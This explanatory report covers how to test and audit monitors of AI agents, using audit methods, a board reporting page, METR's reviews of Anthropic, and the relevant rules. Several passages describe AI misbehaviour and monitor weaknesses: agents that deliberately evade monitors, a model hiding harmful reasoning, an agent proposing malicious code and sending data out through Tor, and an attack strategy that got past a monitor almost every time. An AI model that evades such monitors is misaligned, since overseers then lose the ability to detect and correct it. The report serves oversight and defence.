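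The second of these has caused the most trouble. A bank's payment records, for instance, may reach the auditor in a file that the company downloaded and could have edited. A new paragraph, 10A, deals with such information. In July 2025, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, wrote to the PCAOB that firms still had unanswered questions about the paragraph and that some were concerned about their ability to comply. The PCAOB has published a policy statement on implementing paragraph 10A.

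The US amendments concern what auditors do with their software's results and the data they put into it. They don't set a minimum recall or a maximum false alarm rate, so an auditor who follows them still has to find out how accurate the software is.

### Which methods work for AI monitors

Each of the auditors' methods has an equivalent for AI monitors, but some require software that gives the same answer every time and a tester who can work out the right answer.

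| Audit method | Equivalent for an AI monitor | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Labelled transcripts that the tester runs through the monitor | One correct verdict says little about similar cases |
| Integrated test facility | Seeded actions by test agents in the live system | Very little |
| Parallel simulation | A second monitor, or an expert, judging the same traffic | A disagreement doesn't show which is wrong |
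| Embedded audit module | Fixed rules that record certain actions outside the agent's control | Very little, for actions that a rule can describe |
| AT&T's bookkeeping checks | Counts of transcripts and flags at every stage | Nothing |

Testing with test data changes the most when the tool is a language model. If the payment program holds an invoice for $10,001, an auditor who has read the code can be fairly sure that it will also hold one for $10,002. But a language model that flags the deletion of one folder may not flag the deletion of another if the agent explains the deletion differently. It may not give the same verdict twice on the same transcript. If a monitor flags a transcript on 90% of runs, a tester who runs it once will probably record a success, whereas ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one miss. The tester therefore needs many cases of each type and should run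 at least some of them repeatedly.

The main advantage of parallel simulation is that the auditor can trace each difference between two programs to a rule and decide which program broke it. AI monitors lose this advantage, because somebody has to judge each transcript on which they disagree. Agreement between monitors is also weaker evidence that they are right, since language models are known to share many errors, while two programmers only might misread the same rule.

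An integrated test facility works nearly as well as before, because it does not depend on how the software reaches its decisions. The seeded tests of monitoring pipelines use the same method.

Embedded modules work well for detecting actions that a fixed rule can describe, such as a connection from a test environment that should be offline. The rule always gives the same result for the same input, so ordinary test data is enough to check it.

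AT&T's bookkeeping checks carry over fully because they only count cases. Every agent session should end up in exactly one category. Suppose the service that connects agents to their model records 200,000 sessions in a week, the monitor has scored 188,000, and another 10,000 are on the list of approved exemptions. The remaining 2,000 sessions missed monitoring without an approved exemption. The same check works for the monitor's flags. If the monitor raised 400 flags, the filter discarded 350, reviewers closed 38 and ten are still open, two are missing. A company can run these checks every day without labelled cases or a judgement about what counts as bad.

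Reading the code is one method audit firms use to certify their tools, but it is the method that carries over least to AI monitors. A tester should still read a monitor's prompt, its threshold and the program that passes transcripts to it, because a setting there can switch the monitor off. But nobody can read a language model's weights and work out which transcripts it will flag. If the provider updates the model without giving it a new version number, the tester may not know which model produced last month's results. For tools like that, the FRC expects an audit firm to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. For an AI monitor, running the regression set weekly would do this.

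## What boards and outside auditors need to see

Directors and outside auditors seldom read agents' transcripts. They rely on figures that several people have already summarized, and those summaries may leave out disagreements between a monitor and a reviewer.

### How 400 flags become 20 resolved incidents

Suppose a company's monitor sends 400 flags to its reviewers in one quarter. The reviewers dismiss 380 and escalate 20. The head of the monitoring team tells the risk committee about the 20 escalated cases, because those needed work. Engineers have closed all 20 tickets by the time the committee reports to the board, so the committee writes just one line on the subject, "20 incidents, all resolved."

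The board can't see that the reviewers rejected 95% of the monitor's flags, even though nobody has lied. "Incidents" implies that the company knows how many bad actions there were, but it knows only how many cases its reviewers escalated. "Resolved" could mean that someone restored the lost files, or just that someone closed the ticket. The line would also be the same if the monitor had read only half of the agents' sessions.

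Suppose an independent expert reads all 20 escalated cases and a random 100 of the dismissed ones, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The expert judges 17 of the escalated cases and five of the 100 dismissed ones to be bad. At that rate, all 380 dismissed cases would include about 19 bad ones, with a 95% interval from 8 to 39. By this estimate, the 400 flags contained about 36 bad actions, and the reviewers escalated fewer than half of them.

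### One page for the board

Sending the board everything is the opposite mistake. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is, and raised the company's rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Few directors will read a report that long, and a one-word rating doesn't give them any evidence or reasoning to question.

A single page can hold enough to question. The one below continues the invented example, and its 400 flags exclude planted cases.

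| Item | This quarter | What a director should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor read 85% of agent sessions, and 61% of those in which the agent could delete live data | Which records gave the total number of sessions? |
| Recall | The monitor caught 82 of 100 bad test cases in July (95% interval 73% to 89%) | Who chose the cases, and how many were real? |
| Seeded tests | Reviewers escalated 33 of 60 planted actions (42% to 68%). Nine never reached the monitor, the monitor passed eight, the filter discarded six and reviewers dismissed four | Could the reviewers tell which cases the tester had planted? |
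| Disagreement | Reviewers dismissed 380 of 400 flags. Causes in a sample of 100: missing context 52, monitor error 31, unclear rule 12, reviewer error 5 | What has the company done about the commonest cause? |
| Overturned verdicts | An independent expert overturned five of 100 dismissals and three of 20 escalations | Had the expert seen the earlier verdicts? |
| Time to detection | People recognised half of the planted actions within six days and never recognised 27 of the 60 | When does the clock start? |
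| Changes since the last test | The agents moved to a new model in August, after the recall test | Why should July's recall figure still hold? |
| Known blind spots | Contractors' accounts, agents that handle email, and any agent that deliberately evades the monitor | Who will close each gap, and by when? |

For coverage, a good answer would be billing or access records, not the monitor's own log.

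Directors can also compare the lines to see that the planted actions were probably easier to recognise than the real ones. Reviewers escalated 33 of the 37 planted actions that reached them (89%), but only 17 of the roughly 36 real bad actions that reached them (47%). That gap is too wide to be chance, even allowing for the uncertainty in the 36. If reviewers had escalated only 47% of the planted actions that reached them, the seeded test would have given a result of about 29% instead of 55%.

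Most flags are false when bad actions are rare, so a dismissal rate of 95% is not alarming in itself. It would be more worrying if the expert had seen the reviewers' verdicts first and then overturned no dismissals, because the expert might have deferred to the reviewers.

The question about the clock matters because companies can choose a start time that makes their response look faster. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident on 28 July in which its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. An agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Staff began reviewing within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. That is a fast response, but a director would also want to know how long before the alert the agent had acted.

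Even improvements to a monitoring system can make its test results out of date. Anthropic extended its offline monitoring after publishing its April test results, so those recall and false alarm rates may not apply to the new traffic.

The list of blind spots includes only gaps that somebody has noticed. Anthropic's eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms would not have appeared on it until the eleventh month. A director should also ask how the company would discover a gap that isn't on the list. A good answer would mention a regular test signal, or a comparison of billing records with the monitor's log.

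The board should decide in advance what result would make it act. For example, it might revoke agents' permission to delete live data if reviewers escalate fewer than half of the planted deletions. If the board sets the limit after seeing the figures, managers will be tempted to argue for one that the company has already met.

### What outsiders can learn about Anthropic and OpenAI

The public gets less information than this page provides. GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about offline monitoring of their own agents and concluded that outsiders can't judge from it how well the monitoring works overall. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about offline monitoring of its own agents.

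GovAI makes five recommendations. Anthropic's April 2026 update on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview meets some of them in part.

| GovAI recommends that companies | What Anthropic's April account of monitoring gives |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment | Sampling rates for several kinds of internal traffic, but not how much traffic each kind accounts for |
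| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Four of five planted transcripts |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | No figure |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for | Transcripts from several sources, including a few real ones, but no measure of how realistic the synthetic ones are |

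GovAI says that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a person. The April update does give one such figure, four out of five, so GovAI's description is slightly too strong for that update. Its conclusion still holds, because outsiders have only that one small result to judge how many attacks reach a person, and Anthropic regularly changes the filters.

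OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports is harder to use, because it reveals little about subtle cases.

Together, GovAI's first three figures would let an outsider estimate the share of attacks that end in escalation. But the recommendations about results all concern attacks, so a company could follow every one without revealing how its pipeline handles accidents, such as the two mass deletions that Anthropic's monitor flagged but that never reached a researcher. The recommendations also leave out the number of false alarms, and without it nobody can tell whether reviewers have time to read what they receive. Companies should publish results for accidents too, along with the number of flags per reviewer.

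### What an outside auditor can do

An outside auditor doesn't have to accept the figures on the board's page, and usually starts by reviewing the design. The auditor follows a few agent sessions from the first command to the final verdict, reading the settings, exemptions and labelling rule at each step. This can uncover an untested filter or a route that bypasses the monitor, but it can't establish how often the monitor is right.

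To check the figures, the auditor runs the monitor again on a sample of stored transcripts and has other experts label them without seeing the company's verdicts. The auditor has to choose the transcripts at random from the complete log. If the company chooses them, good results are not evidence about the rest of the log.

The auditor can also plant test cases. One senior person outside the monitoring team has to approve this, so that somebody can stop a test action that goes wrong, but the reviewers shouldn't know the dates. The company's seeded tests may use the same few scenarios every quarter, so the auditor can write new scenarios to check whether the monitor has merely been tuned to the old ones.

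Of these checks, reading the raw disputes takes the least effort and is the most likely to show that a summary such as "20 incidents, all resolved" is incomplete. The auditor asks for the reviewers' original verdicts, including any that were later changed, and reads a random sample of the dismissals. In the example, reading 100 dismissals was enough to find five bad actions that were missing from the board's paper. If the company has kept only the final verdicts, the auditor should report that as a finding.

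A company's internal auditors can do much of this year-round. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists subjects on which internal audit could give assurance, including logging, monitoring, incident response, board oversight and escalation. Internal auditors can read transcripts too sensitive to leave the company. But because they work for the company, they should report to the board rather than to the managers who run the agents.

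### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and a board should know which one it is paying for. Shareholders get reasonable assurance from the audit of a company's annual accounts. The auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are materially correct. Limited assurance involves much less testing, and the auditor says only that it found nothing to suggest the figures are materially wrong.

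For the board's page, the two might look like this:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Interview staff, read the design, and check the figures against the logs and each other | Also relabel random samples, repeat the calculations, and plant actions on live routes throughout the quarter |
| Conclusion | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that these figures are materially misstated" | "In our opinion, these figures are fairly stated" |
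| What it could easily miss | Bad actions that reviewers wrongly dismissed | Bad actions of a kind that nobody thought to plant |

An auditor giving limited assurance might well have accepted the claim "20 incidents, all resolved", because the log does contain 20 escalated cases with closed tickets. Reasonable assurance would have required the auditor to read some of the dismissals.

Even with reasonable assurance on these figures, the monitor may not be good enough. The auditor could confirm that it caught 82 of 100 test cases when the company needs it to catch 95. To give an opinion on whether the monitor is effective, the auditor needs a standard to judge it against, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that there was none. The company and the auditor therefore have to write one, such as "reviewers escalate at least 95% of planted deletions within a day", and publish it with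 the opinion. To show with 95% confidence that this standard is met, the auditor would have to plant at least 59 deletions and see reviewers escalate every one within a day.

Any opinion also applies to a past period. If the company changes the agent's model the following week, directors can't assume the opinion covers the new model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed public example of outside review is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. METR judges whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning support the company's conclusions about catastrophic risk, but it does not give assurance in the accountants' sense. Monitoring is only part of Anthropic's case, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

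METR had good access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests of the model. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked for evidence of how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's own judgement would depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

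In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR assessed five redactions. It judged each by its scope, the reason given for it, whether it balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as intellectual property, but one of those contained only commercially sensitive information. METR accepted all five but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

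A review of redactions can't cover information that a company left out of its report. METR learned in private correspondence that one of Anthropic's scans of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, though a basic human check of those environments was reassuring. It also learned that an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could hide a side task had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. The problems with the experiment made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in the other experiments. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information in its report.

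Disagreements can shrink in this process too. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues by revising its report, which is a good result. But if METR had not published both sets of numbers, someone who read only the final documents would underestimate how much METR and Anthropic had disagreed. In the 2026 review, METR similarly marks the issues it dropped or downgraded after hearing from Anthropic privately.

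Anthropic and METR had a disagreement about monitoring that remained unresolved in 2025. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that the model might not need to write down simple reasoning about a harmful aim, so Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring. If METR is right, a monitor that looks for bad intentions in the agent's written reasoning will miss some of them, so it also has to judge the agent's actions.

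METR agreed in its first two reviews that the risk was low. Its third review, in May 2026, was harsher (METR, 2026). It examined the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, partly based on a small staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

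The summary "METR agrees" would be accurate but would omit the finding that the evidence was inadequate. The survey mistake also occurs in monitoring, where a company can just as easily count unread sessions as sessions in which nothing happened.

METR has since taken a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. That statement is more useful to a reader than a count of the redactions would be.

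### Who could have asked for a review in August 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic can also commission a review voluntarily, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can require one. Anthropic gave the Trust this power on 29 April, along with the power to approve the reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust could therefore have asked for a public or private review of all or part of the August report. According to thezvi and The Next Web, which covered the report after its release, the Trust had not done so.

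The compulsory rule probably did not apply, because Anthropic apparently did not consider the research threshold crossed. It said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The August report includes a review by Claude, which thezvi says raised at least one of his own concerns. Such a review can be useful, but it isn't an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model. METR's investigation, which Anthropic announced in September, is independent but covers the cybersecurity incidents, not the report.

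Thezvi argues that the Trust should ask for an outside review next time at the latest. The case is strong, because the August report disclosed that the February one had relied on classifiers that were switched off for contractors. An outside reviewer might also have missed that gap, but could have asked how Anthropic knew the classifiers were running everywhere.

The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who work on the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticise the company freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

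Anthropic also promises to have a third party review about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time without testing any monitors.

Anthropic's directors usually receive a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers. They receive the internal feedback along with the report, so they can see objections that the final text leaves out.

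### What the rules require

None of the main rules that might apply to an AI monitor sets a minimum recall or explicitly requires a company to plant test cases. The EU's AI Act, US guidance for banks and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 come close in different ways.

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, lists human oversight, automatic logging and accuracy among these duties. They do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are:

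| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Companies that use these systems must monitor how they work, but the Act doesn't separately require them to validate their monitoring tools. That duty may exist indirectly, because a company would struggle to show that its oversight is effective if it depended on an untested monitor, but nobody can be sure until regulators start enforcing these provisions. A coding agent at a software company will usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

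Until 17 April 2026, the main document for US banks was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on managing the risk of errors in models. It told banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate the model. That day, the Federal Reserve replaced the letter with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it expects to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Leung, who writes about compliance, points out in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (2026) that the new guidance is not enforceable on its own.

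The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). The consultancy Patomak says the guidance still covers other kinds of AI model. The regulators have promised to ask for public input on AI models, Protiviti reports, but for now banks have to work out for themselves how to validate a language model.

Whether the guidance covers a monitor can therefore depend on the monitor's technical design. The guidance covers a bank's credit model and may also cover a drift detector that monitors it. It doesn't cover an AI agent or a language model that reads the agent's transcripts, but it might cover a small classifier that reads the same transcripts and generates no text. A bank would do better to validate all its monitors, whether or not the guidance covers them.

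ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for managing AI, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with this standard, among others. Like ISO's other management-system standards, it requires an organisation to choose methods of monitoring and measurement that give valid results. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring validation, but the organisation decides what counts as valid. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for checking its AI systems, though directors still have to ask for the test results.

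In December 2026, a company could comply with every part of these rules then in force without ever testing its monitor on a planted case, so boards that want such tests will have to ask for them.

### Disclosure and the risk of evasion

Companies have good reason to withhold some of this information, since it could help an agent or an attacker avoid the monitor. Anthropic admits that its defences "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". It left out of the public update descriptions of its monitoring pipeline's worst weaknesses, partly so that future models wouldn't find them in search results or training data.

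The evidence on how much such details help is mixed. In METR's test of the pipeline, a human attacker's best strategy got past the monitor almost every time. When the tester gave AI models varying amounts of detail about that strategy, the monitor still caught the attacks in 14 of 15 groups. Knowing the weakness evidently did not help those models much, but more capable models may make better use of it.

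Most of the figures on the board's page would be little help to an attacker. An agent that knows reviewers escalate 55% of planted actions still doesn't know how to avoid escalation. A list of unmonitored accounts or the filter's rules for discarding flags would be far more useful to it. GovAI's first recommendation is the most sensitive of the five because a breakdown of coverage by type of deployment shows where monitoring is absent. Anthropic has nevertheless published some sampling rates, including one of 0.2%, so it evidently considers some of this risk acceptable.

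Secrecy also has drawbacks, because questions from outsiders are one way to find a company's mistakes. The company's own mistakes caused the contractor gap and left agents on the sensitive cluster unmonitored, and there is no sign that anyone exploited published information to cause either problem. This favours openness but is not conclusive, because a successful evasion might never become known.

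A company can reasonably publish how well its monitor performs and withhold details that would help someone evade it. The public can see overall coverage, recall, time to detection, and the results of seeded tests with the number of cases. The board also needs a list of every open gap, with the person responsible and a date for closing it, but doesn't need to know how to exploit the gaps. An outside auditor has to see everything, including any way of switching the monitor off, and should say publicly whether the withheld details would change a reader's conclusions. Once the company has closed a gap, it has much less reason to keep it secret and should publish what went wrong.
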